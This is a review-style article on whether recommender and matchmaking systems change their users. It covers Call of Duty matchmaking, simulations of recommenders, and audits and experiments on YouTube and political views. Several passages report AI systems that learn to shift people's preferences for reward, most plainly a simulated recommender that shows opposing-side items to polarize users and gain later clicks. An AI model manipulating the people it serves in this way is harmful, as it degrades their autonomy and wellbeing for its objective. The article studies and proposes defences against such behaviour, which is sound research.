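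These results don't contradict the EA simulation, because Activision varied how strictly it matched people by skill and did not test pairings chosen to minimize quitting. The experiment shows that matchmaking affects whether real people keep playing. But Activision was defending a practice that many fans disliked, and it chose what to publish. A month of data also can't establish its forecast that weaker players would keep leaving until only the best remained.

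Activision says its matchmaker prioritizes a good connection and a short wait, then considers skill and other factors. Its engineers use return rates, quit rates and surveys to tune the matchmaker, so players' responses influence its objective, but Activision does not describe a system that predicts whether each player will quit. It also reports that players quit less when they say they are having more fun, which suggests that keeping people in a match partly depends on giving them what they already like.

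Retention has not determined every matchmaking decision in Call of Duty. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) defended not offering a mode without skill matching, on the grounds that weaker players would avoid it. Yet the developer Treyarch later made "minimal skill consideration" the default in Black Ops 7, according to PC Gamer's *After warring with fans for years, Black Ops 7 will finally ditch aggressive skill-based matchmaking*. The game's system changed again in 2026, with a promise of better team balancing and more varied matches. Mahmoud (2026), in *Call of Duty offers ‘clarity’ on new matchmaking system*, notes that a full explanation of how the system makes matches would still be useful. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gives to keeping people playing.

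### Two separate tests

A system's score may be computed from human responses, and the system may be able to raise its score by changing people. A system can have either of these properties, both, or neither.

| System | Is the score computed from human responses? | Can changing people raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Go program trained by self-play | No | No |
| Cicero | No | Yes |
| Engagement-based matchmaker, if match results had no effect on quitting | Yes | No |
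| Engagement-based matchmaker, if match results do affect quitting | Yes | Yes |

The hypothetical matchmaker in the third row comes from Chen and colleagues. They point out that if a player's risk of quitting depends only on what happened before the match, their method can do no better than random pairing. The objective would still be the number of people who keep playing, but the matchmaker could not affect it.

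A yes in the last column does not mean that people's preferences have changed. Cicero, for example, influenced other players' beliefs and plans. A win may make a player who has been losing want another match without making them value the game more. To distinguish a temporary desire to play from a lasting change in preference, researchers could randomly assign players to different kinds of matchmaking, then ask them months later how much they want to play and whether they are glad of the time they spent.

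Even when an AI can raise its score by changing people, what the score is based on affects how long an influence remains useful. An ally's trust can't improve Cicero's result after the final turn, whereas a matchmaker scored on retention gains each time the same person returns. If a season of well-timed wins made someone care more about the game, the matchmaker's score would benefit for as long as that change lasted.

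## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

The best-known argument that recommenders gain by changing people comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. According to Computing's *Social media*, he made the same claim in his BBC Reith Lectures.

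Such an algorithm can get more clicks from a user whose tastes are concentrated. Suppose one user clicks on sports and politics articles with probability 0.5 each, and another clicks on politics with probability 0.9 and sports with probability 0.1. Their average interest is the same, but a recommender that knows their tastes averages 0.5 clicks per article from the first user and 0.9 from the second. Predictability alone doesn't help the algorithm, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable.

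Russell describes this as already happening. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum for evidence of it. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that current ones did, because people are hard to change and an algorithm gains far more by showing them what they would click anyway. A commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation, in which the algorithm shows extreme political content because it attracts clicks, and people become more extreme as a side effect of seeing it.

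No one in the discussion produced a study that could decide between these explanations, but reallyeli suggested telling them apart by asking whether training would select the same algorithm if extreme content did not make people more predictable. Researchers can remove that effect only in a simulation, where they write the rules for how users respond. Three simulations became the main technical support for Russell's hypothesis.

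### Incentives that selection reveals

Krueger and colleagues call a system's incentive to change its users hidden if the system would gain from changing them but never learns to do so. They call the incentive revealed if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn to act on it more often than chance. To find out which training methods reveal incentives, they wrote two unit tests, which are small checks of a single property. In each test, a system can improve its score either by doing its task or by altering the situation it will face next, and it passes if it only does the task.

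In one test, the system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The system can therefore make a worse prediction now to get an easier task later. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an expected squared error of 1 on each, or 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for the first number every round raises its expected error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25.

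The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the system plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. The system is set to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failing the test because it represents changing the user for the sake of later reward.

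Ordinary training methods passed both tests, but population-based training often failed them. This method runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. Each learner still optimizes only its immediate reward, but the method ranks learners by their reward in the last round of the interval. In that round, a learner that always cooperates earns 0 and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the method copies the cooperator. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals.

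The incentive could emerge even without this selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although it too was set to ignore later rewards. It usually repeated its last move, so the higher rewards that follow cooperation tended to arrive when it was cooperating again. Krueger and colleagues had to choose special starting conditions to get this result. Still, setting a system to ignore later rewards does not guarantee that it will behave that way.

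Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that invests in one copy leaves the benefit to the next learner there, so investing no longer improves its chances of selection. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior nearly to the level seen in ordinary training. However, with a population of ten and selection after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

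Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click and put it at the top. The user became more interested in that article's topic, and types of user who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training, which selected among 20 learners by accuracy, produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further.

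That could have been a by-product of accuracy, since a better predictor shows people more of what they already like. The paper therefore also compares the two methods at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did, but at low accuracy it changed them less. This is better evidence that selection favored learners that changed their users, at least among strong performers.

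Context swapping failed in the news simulation. The 20 copies started with identical users, but the learners changed the users differently in each copy. A learner that moved to a new copy therefore had to serve users with different tastes, for whom different recommendations were best. In the unit tests, by contrast, the intended behavior was the same in every copy.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran a version of the news simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Context swapping reduced the drift in users' interests at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the learners more accurate, and the drift became larger. They also point out that each learner eventually returns to copies it has already visited, so the method weakens the incentive without removing it.

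### Polarizing users for later clicks

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first circulated in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) study reinforcement learning directly. They criticize the earlier work for using population-based training on small networks, because most researchers don't build long-horizon recommenders that way.

They begin with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark a system's decisions, the circumstances it faces and its rewards. A system can have an incentive to control some variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. For a recommender, the intended chain is

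recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

A second chain runs through something the system never observes:

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

To show why the diagram needs to include opinions, they describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Users' opinions therefore affect what they click next, even though the records don't include them, and recommendations can change those opinions.

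Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes people's opinions to raise its long-term reward. A system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on opinions. This is close to the comparison reallyeli had proposed on the forum.

In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. There are five users, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

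| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items rises, up to a limit of 0.75. The reverse holds for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule from research that found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified.

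Polarizing a user can increase the expected number of clicks. If the recommender shows the strong-left user only left-wing items, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If showing eight right-wing items first were enough to raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items to 0.75, the expected total would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks. Even if it took 16 right-wing items to reach the 0.75 limit, the expected total would be 12.1, slightly more than from showing only left-wing items.

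The recommender learned by Q-learning, this time with later rewards included. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist items, which helped it identify the user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing items, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. Without the polarizing effect, it would have had no reason to keep showing items that these users click one time in ten, so the second quarter is good evidence that it was exploiting user tampering. It used the same strategy on simulated users not used in training.

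By contrast, the recommender mostly followed the centrist user's existing tastes. The simulation gives this user no opposing side, so no recommendation could make the centrist more polarized. The recommender had therefore not simply learned to push everyone in one direction.

Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the polarizing strategy earned about the same total as a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. They consider this a further reason for concern, because training kept producing the polarizing strategy although a comparable alternative was available. But the crude rule also polarizes people a little by chance, since about three of its ten random items come from the opposing side. The result leaves room for zdgroff's doubt, because planning to polarize people brought little more than a simple rule did,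 even where the researchers had made polarization easy.

### Estimating shifts from people's choices

Both of these simulations use a hand-written rule for how people change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues sought a method that a company could apply to its own records before releasing a new recommender. Those records contain what each person saw and chose, but not what the person wanted.

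The method needs an assumption that connects wants to choices. Let u be a list of numbers that describes a user's preferences and x a list of the same length that describes an item. The value of the item to the user is u·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. The probability that the user chooses the item is proportional to

s(x) × exp(β u·x)

where s(x) is the share of such items in the list on display and β measures how consistently the user picks what they value. If a list contains equal numbers of items worth 1 and items worth 0, a user with β = 1 chooses the better kind 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 does so 98% of the time.

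A neural network reads a user's past recommendation lists and choices and estimates the user's current preferences. A formula turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people chose. The network can then simulate how users would respond to an unreleased recommender. It simulates a choice, adds it to the history, updates its estimate of the user's preferences and repeats.

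Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences were known, so that they could check its estimates. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten choices each. It estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of preference change, and it still did well when the assumed choice formula was somewhat wrong. That formula would be harder to check on real people, because their true preferences are never recorded.

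A company also needs a standard for deciding which preference shifts to worry about. Carroll and colleagues use two standards, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which roughly substitute for having no recommender. They then score the items the user actually chose by how valuable those items would have been under each set of preferences. The scores below are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

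| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But the items its users chose had about zero value when judged by their initial preferences. The system had moved most users' preferences away from where they started and into one small region of the possible preferences.

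The penalized systems' objective gives equal weight to engagement, value by initial preferences and value by the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. A penalized system therefore scores lower when it shows items that only a changed user would like. In the long-horizon version, the penalty raised value by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is a substantial loss for a company that sells advertising. Compared with the ordinary myopic system, the loss is about 8%.

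The penalty also worked when the recommender trained only on users simulated by the neural network. But the network overestimated the value of the long-horizon recommender without a penalty, which changed people most. Judged by users' initial preferences, the estimated value was 1.28 and the true value was −0.08. The network still ranked that recommender below the penalized one, so a company could have used the estimates to choose between the two but not to judge how much harm the worse one would do.

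### Why myopic systems also shift users

Judged by users' initial preferences, the myopic recommender scored 1.99, far below the penalized long-horizon system's 6.21. It pushed people toward the same region as the long-horizon system, though less strongly, even though it ignored later rewards. The cause was a feedback loop in which users adjusted their tastes toward what they expected to see and the recommender followed those tastes.

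The rerun of the news simulation separates this effect from the incentive more directly. Farquhar and colleagues included a recommender that chose at random and learned nothing. Users' interests still drifted, because people in that simulation become more interested in anything they see. Their interests drifted faster when they saw the same topic more often, as they do with an accurate recommender, so accuracy alone was enough to speed up the change.

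In these simulations, a short horizon reduced the shift in users' preferences because it removed the incentive to sacrifice clicks now for a more profitable user later. The remaining shift came from how users respond to what they see, so a company that wants to avoid changing people cannot rely on a short horizon.

### Removing the incentive or penalizing the shift

Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, which leaves out the undesirable path in the causal diagram. It gives the system credit for every effect of its action except the effect that runs through changed preferences. Let U(a, Z) be the total reward when the system takes action a and the user has preferences Z. An ordinary long-horizon system chooses a to maximize U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the preferences that a will bring about. A system with a path-specific objective instead maximizes U(a, Z(d)), where Z(d)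 is the preferences that some default action d would bring about.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it takes the long way and collects 1. If the person falls in by accident, it uses the short path. Similarly, a recommender with this objective could adapt to tastes that had changed for other reasons but would gain nothing from changing them itself.

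In the news simulation, three versions of this objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% added to training time. One version held preferences at their starting values, one simulated them under random recommendations and one assumed a natural rate of change. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive is enough only where unplanned influence is unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but they treat this as an empirical question.

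Over more than one step, experiments alone cannot show how much of a recommender's reward came through changes in the user's preferences, so the designer has to use a simulation or make further assumptions. The simplest option is to model a person's preferences once and keep scoring the system by that model. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date, so someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender would still be shown little political content.

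A penalty on preference shifts is a stronger measure because it discourages the system from changing people even by accident, but it can also discourage changes that people would welcome. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a more flexible form that limits both the total shift the system may cause over a period and the shift at each step. If designers can't observe preferences, they could compare the choices people make in one fixed situation after using different systems. All of these methods need some standard for how people would or should have changed, and Carroll and colleagues' random recommendations are only one possible standard.

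### What the modelers assumed

In all three simulations, as the researchers acknowledge, users can be changed and the recommender benefits when they change. In the news simulation, interest in whatever appears at the top always rises, and Krueger and colleagues emphasize that their simulated users are built to change. Their experiment tests whether the training method makes the change larger.

Carroll and colleagues adapted a theory from economics in which people partly choose their preferences and give some weight to how easy each will be to satisfy. They made users choose more consistently in two regions of preference space, so that a recommender could get more engagement there. They chose this setting so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and note that real settings may not have that property. Russell's premise that some people are easier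 to serve because they are more predictable is therefore an assumption of the simulation, not a result.

The simulations make different assumptions about how people respond to what they see. In the news simulation, seeing a topic makes people like it more. In the political simulation, seeing the other side's articles makes people like their own side's articles more. If a recommender used the political strategy on the news simulation's users, it would make left-wing readers more interested in right-wing articles, which is the opposite of what the strategy needs. Both recommenders succeeded because each adapted to its own simulated users. These results suggest that if people's preferences can be changed in a way that raises a recommender's reward, common training methods can find that way. They do not show how real people's preferences would change, or by how much.

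The simulated users also never notice that a feed is changing them, and they cannot decide to resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who use a platform less to limit how far their opinions drift. If many people do this, changing them reduces their future use of the platform, so a long-horizon system would have less incentive to change them. The political simulation also treats preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests as the same thing, so a higher probability of clicking in it need not mean that preferences have shifted.

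### Models trained on real data

Newer recommenders learn from records of real behavior how people respond, instead of using a hand-written rule. Most of the researchers who build them want to increase engagement, not to find out whether preferences change, but their results show whether planning ahead increases engagement.

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, trained a long-horizon recommender on Yambda-5B, a large public collection of music-streaming records. The recommender earns 1 point when a listener likes a track and up to 0.1 points depending on what share of the track they play. A second model, trained on the same records, predicts how a listener will respond to a series of recommendations. They estimate that the long-horizon recommender earns more per session than recommenders trained to predict the next track. According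 to the second model, it earns even more when it simulates listeners' future responses before choosing each track.

Such a system could in principle learn that one song makes people respond better to another. But its training does little to reward permanent changes in taste. A reward's weight falls by a tenth with each step into the future, so a like 20 tracks ahead counts for only 12% of a like now, and nothing after the session ends counts at all. If a listener responds differently by the end of an evening, mood and boredom are more likely explanations than a new taste.

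*RecoMind* (2025) compares a long-horizon policy for recommending videos with one based only on the user's next response. In simulated sessions, the long-horizon policy increased the number of videos watched by 2.9% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 9.1%, and it reduced the number hidden by 2.5%. The comparison does not show whether these gains came from better variety or ordering, or from changes in the users themselves.

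A simulator can also be too crude to model preference shifts. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) tests its recommender in KuaiSim, a simulator built from data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. An inspection found that simulated clicks varied little between users, although likes depended more on individual taste. If simulated users click alike whatever their tastes, a recommender scored on clicks gains nothing by changing those tastes.

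Some researchers use language models to simulate users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a permanent profile drawn from its history and a second profile that the language model revises after rounds of recommendations. The second profile can represent richer changes than a single click probability can, but those changes are the model's guess at how people develop and would need checking against real people before they could count as evidence.

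A field experiment shows how easy it is to mistake a change in the recommender for a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a randomly chosen group more videos in which celebrities urged them to rest. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

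This pattern, a short period of unusual content followed by higher engagement, would look like successful manipulation in one of the simulations. Luo and colleagues instead argue that the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. These people's response to the campaign revealed their preference, so the recommender showed them more celebrity content afterward. Changes in people's feeds support this account, although they don't rule out that some people acquired a taste for celebrities during the campaign. The platform gained in either case, but it had not planned to, since the campaign was meant to reduce use.

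### Long-horizon training on live platforms

Companies have used reinforcement learning on real users for years. One reply to zdgroff pointed out that Facebook had experimented with using it to choose which notifications to send, which suggests at least some planning ahead. YouTube has published more detail. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one correction in YouTube's system nearly tripled how often it nominated videos from outside the usual top ranks, and another increased watch time by 0.85%. YouTube's researchers did not isolate how much of the gain came from taking later responses into account or measure whether viewers' preferences changed.

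Not every live system that uses reinforcement learning has a long horizon. Matveev and colleagues write that deployed systems such as Kuaishou's OneRec are trained to agree with the platform's existing ranking model and do not directly optimize long-term reward. Such a system's horizon depends on what the ranking model predicts. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) also describes recommendation as reinforcement learning, but it treats users' interests as part of an environment that exists independently of any one recommender. Its model learns to imitate earlier recommenders and predict feedback, which is different from learning how to change users.

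It is also hard to train directly on whether people come back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are rare and delayed, and that any single recommendation accounts for only a small part of them. The paper instead looks for behavior within a session that predicts later use. About 4% of people who had been using the service little moved to sustained higher use. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content predicted this change, while several shallower signals stopped predicting it once the analysis corrected for how much people had seen. A system that maximizes saves and deep engagement pursues long-term use only indirectly, and it may encourage behavior that accompanies growing interest without causing it.

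Published work shows that platforms use some long-horizon methods and that the reported gains are small. None of it shows a live recommender giving up clicks now to make a person more profitable later. A gain of less than 1% doesn't rule this out, since a small average could hide large effects on a few people.

A company could check whether its recommender has learned to change its users by making the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define exploitation. It would train a second recommender on a model of its users in which earlier recommendations have no effect on later tastes, then compare the two systems' choices for the same people. It would then investigate cases in which only the original recommender shows something the person is unlikely to click. Some of these cases would be harmless, because a recommender also shows unlikely items to learn what a person enjoys. If the original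 kept showing such items to people whose tastes it already knew well, and mostly to those who are easiest to influence, that would be much stronger evidence for Russell's claim than any simulation has provided.

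## YouTube recommendations and political views

Critics have accused YouTube's recommender of changing viewers' politics. In a 2018 New York Times essay, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that its algorithm "appears to constantly up the stakes." In her examples, videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, treat her essay as one of the clearest statements of the "rabbit hole" claim.

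For YouTube's recommendations to make people's political views more extreme, they have to lead people to more extreme videos than they would otherwise watch, and watching those videos has to change their views. Either could be true without the other. A viewer might follow recommendations to an extreme video and reject it, while someone who found the same video through a friend might be persuaded. A weaker claim, known as the filter bubble, is that recommendations keep offering videos from the viewer's own political side, without becoming more extreme.

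### Whether recommendations lead to more extreme videos

Someone who watches far-right videos will probably see more of them in the sidebar, but this doesn't show that YouTube's recommendations changed what the person watches. A better test compares what the person watches with what they would have watched without relying on recommendations, but most early audits could not make this comparison. According to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022), these audits often started from a chosen video and did not account for how YouTube adjusts recommendations to a user's history.

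Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to compare what people chose to watch with what YouTube recommended. They selected 125 stretches of 120 videos each from the viewing histories of real US desktop users, including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. The first bot then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three chose only from recommendations. The second took the top sidebar video, the third a random sidebar video and the fourth a random video from the home page.

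For people who mostly watched centrist channels, all four bots watched similar, fairly neutral videos. For heavy far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched much less partisan videos than the people themselves had. Every 20 extra far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap between the person and the top-of-sidebar bot by about 0.06 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap stayed about the same from the first recommended video to the sixtieth, whereas a rabbit hole would have narrowed it as the bots' videos became more extreme.

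In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to videos that a moderate person had watched. After about 30 moderate videos, the sidebar no longer reflected the earlier history. The home page adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not, on average, pull people toward partisan videos faster than they went on their own. It is weaker evidence about whether YouTube made extreme videos easier to find. Someone who wants far-right videos can pick out the few that appear among 30 sidebar items, but a bot that picks at random will mostly miss them. Earlier recommendations had also helped shape each person's history, so the comparison can't separate tastes people brought to YouTube from tastes YouTube helped create. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the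 partisanship scores applied to whole channels, not individual videos.

Data from real users support the same conclusion. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recorded both what YouTube recommended and what people watched. On a scale of political slant where zero is neutral and higher numbers are more conservative, the news and political videos recommended to very conservative participants averaged 0.35, while the ones they chose averaged 0.59.

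Audits disagree about smaller effects. Liu and colleagues describe an audit with 100,000 automated accounts, which concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content, although extremity increased only slightly along a chain of recommendations. They also describe a study of real users that found a center-right bias in everyone's recommendations. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) used 360 bots and reached the opposite conclusion in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. The direction of any overall skew is unsettled, but none of these studies found the steep escalation that Tufekci described.

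### Who watches extremist videos

Extremist channels have a small audience. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record what 1,181 US participants watched and what YouTube recommended to them, for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. Only 6.1% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. About 85% of the views of extremist channel videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel.

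Many of these viewers already held hostile attitudes. The researchers used 851 participants' answers to a 2018 survey measuring hostile sexism, or resentment toward women, to predict how long people would watch "alternative" channels, a category that earlier research had called anti-woke. Predicted viewing was 0.4 minutes a week for people with the lowest possible score and 383 minutes for those with the highest, though the second figure is very uncertain (range 76 to 1,933). Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not after the researchers controlled for hostile sexism.

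Among people who did not subscribe to alternative or extremist channels, 3% watched a video from one of them after YouTube recommended it. That is rare, but YouTube has over 250 million active users in the United States, so 3% could be several million people. Recommendations matter more once someone starts watching. When participants watched an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, said in an announcement from Dartmouth that YouTube was still hosting this content for free and "funneling it to subscribers."

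The 2018 survey shows that the hostility came before the viewing in 2020, but it doesn't identify the source of that hostility. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may already have radicalized susceptible people before 2019, when it changed its recommender to show less of what it calls borderline content. YouTube claimed the changes cut viewing of such content by 50% to 70%. Researchers can't rerun the old system, so the best evidence on the first link applies only to the period after those changes.

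### Four experiments on a copy of YouTube

Testing the second link requires human participants because bots have no political views. Liu and colleagues built a site that looked and worked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recruited 8,883 people in the United States.

| Study | Topic | People recruited | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun control | 2,583 | Mix of recommendations |
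| 2 | Minimum wage | 2,442 | Mix of recommendations |
| 3 | Minimum wage | 2,826 | Mix of recommendations |
| 4 | Minimum wage | 1,032 | Whether the videos became more extreme |

In the first three studies, participants answered questions about their politics and came back about a week later to watch videos. The first video took a side on the issue. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants then chose each of the next four videos from a set of four recommendations. On the balanced version of the site, two recommendations took the same side as the video just watched and two took the other. On the slanted version, three took the same side and one took the other. Participants could skip the rest of a video after 30 seconds, and they watched for 23 minutes on average.

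The slant was milder than three to one suggests, because it followed the last video and not the viewer. Someone choosing at random on the slanted site would pick a video from the starting side with probability 0.75 the first time. The second time, the probability would be

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

and it would then fall to 0.563 and 0.531. The average over four choices is 0.617, about 12 percentage points more than on the balanced site. The slant moved conservatives' actual choices toward their own side by 12 points and liberals' by 6. Over four choices, 12 points amounts to about half a video.

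After watching, participants answered five or eight questions about the policy, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted recommendations had a detectable effect on this score in only two groups, both in the third study. Compared with their counterparts on the balanced site, conservatives scored 0.03 higher, and moderates who had started with a conservative video scored 0.05 higher. Liu and colleagues found no reliable effects on trust in the media or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one.

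The smallest effect that each of these studies had an 80% chance of detecting ranged from 0.02 to 0.04. One step on a five-point question is worth 0.25, so an effect of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step in the same direction on every question, and an effect of 0.02 if 8% did. The experiments could therefore have missed a small average shift but probably not a large one.

The experiments could also detect persuasion. Among moderates on the slanted site, those who started with a conservative video finished slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. On the balanced site, the starting video made no detectable difference. Slanted recommendations may have reinforced the first video's effect, but detecting an effect on only one site doesn't prove that the effects on the two sites differed.

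The real YouTube recommendations that Liu and colleagues had collected did not become more extreme from one video to the next, so the fourth study tested the rabbit hole directly. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their views, but the political side the videos took had a modest effect on moderates.

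Slanted recommendations also changed how long some people stayed on the site. In the third study, moderates who started with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In the first study, moderates who started with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less. A slant that suits the viewer would therefore help a recommender maximize viewing time, but one that doesn't could reduce it.

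### Steering YouTube toward news

Yu and colleagues changed recommendations on YouTube itself. They recruited 2,142 frequent users for a month-long experiment in late 2022 and early 2023, and analyzed data from the 1,188 who stayed active enough. In one group, a browser extension played news videos in the background every ten minutes for two weeks, so YouTube treated them as part of each person's watch history. The videos came from a politically balanced set of news channels. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no changes.

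The banner had no detectable effect, but the background videos did. In the background-video group, news made up 7.9% of recommendations and 4.5% of viewing in the first week. These shares rose to 16.4% and 18.7% during the two weeks of treatment. In the week after treatment, news made up 19.0% of recommendations but only 8.7% of viewing.

The extra viewing in that last week doesn't show that people had acquired a taste for news, because YouTube was also recommending much more news to them. They watched 0.46 percentage points of news for every point recommended, down from 0.57 before the treatment, so they were, if anything, less inclined to take up the recommendations. The final week fell around Christmas and New Year for most participants, which may explain part of the drop.

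A survey at the end of the treatment found no link between how much more news people had watched and their political participation, ability to judge false claims, affective polarization or support for democratic norms. This is weaker evidence than the result on viewing, because Yu and colleagues assigned the treatment at random but compared attitudes by how much news people had watched, which also depends on their own choices. Balanced news also gives people little reason to move toward either party, so the result bears more on whether news makes people better informed or less hostile than on radicalization.

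### How far the null results reach

The 23 minutes of video in Liu and colleagues' experiments may seem too little to radicalize anyone. They reply that the median exposure in comparable experiments published in the same journal over the past decade was 101 seconds, and that many of those experiments changed people's attitudes. But a longer session doesn't ensure a large contrast between groups. In the first three studies, both groups could choose videos from both sides, and the slant of the recommendations changed conservatives' viewing by only about half a video. The fourth study had a stronger contrast, but on only one issue.

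Repeated exposure could matter even if one session does little. If each session moved people by 0.001, an experiment of this size would not detect it, but 100 sessions would move them by 0.1 if the effects added up. They might not add up, because people forget and hear other arguments between sessions. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a follow-up survey of participants in the first two studies about a week later. The researchers did not analyze the answers because they had found no substantial effects immediately after viewing.

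An average could also hide large changes in a few highly susceptible people. If 1% of participants moved by half the length of the scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.005, far less than the experiments could detect. This is a serious possibility because Chen and colleagues found that 0.6% of people did most of the extremist viewing. In a study of 2,700 people, that share would be about 16 participants, split between the groups. The null results are evidence against mass radicalization but provide little evidence about rare cases, which could still be important if they lead to violence.

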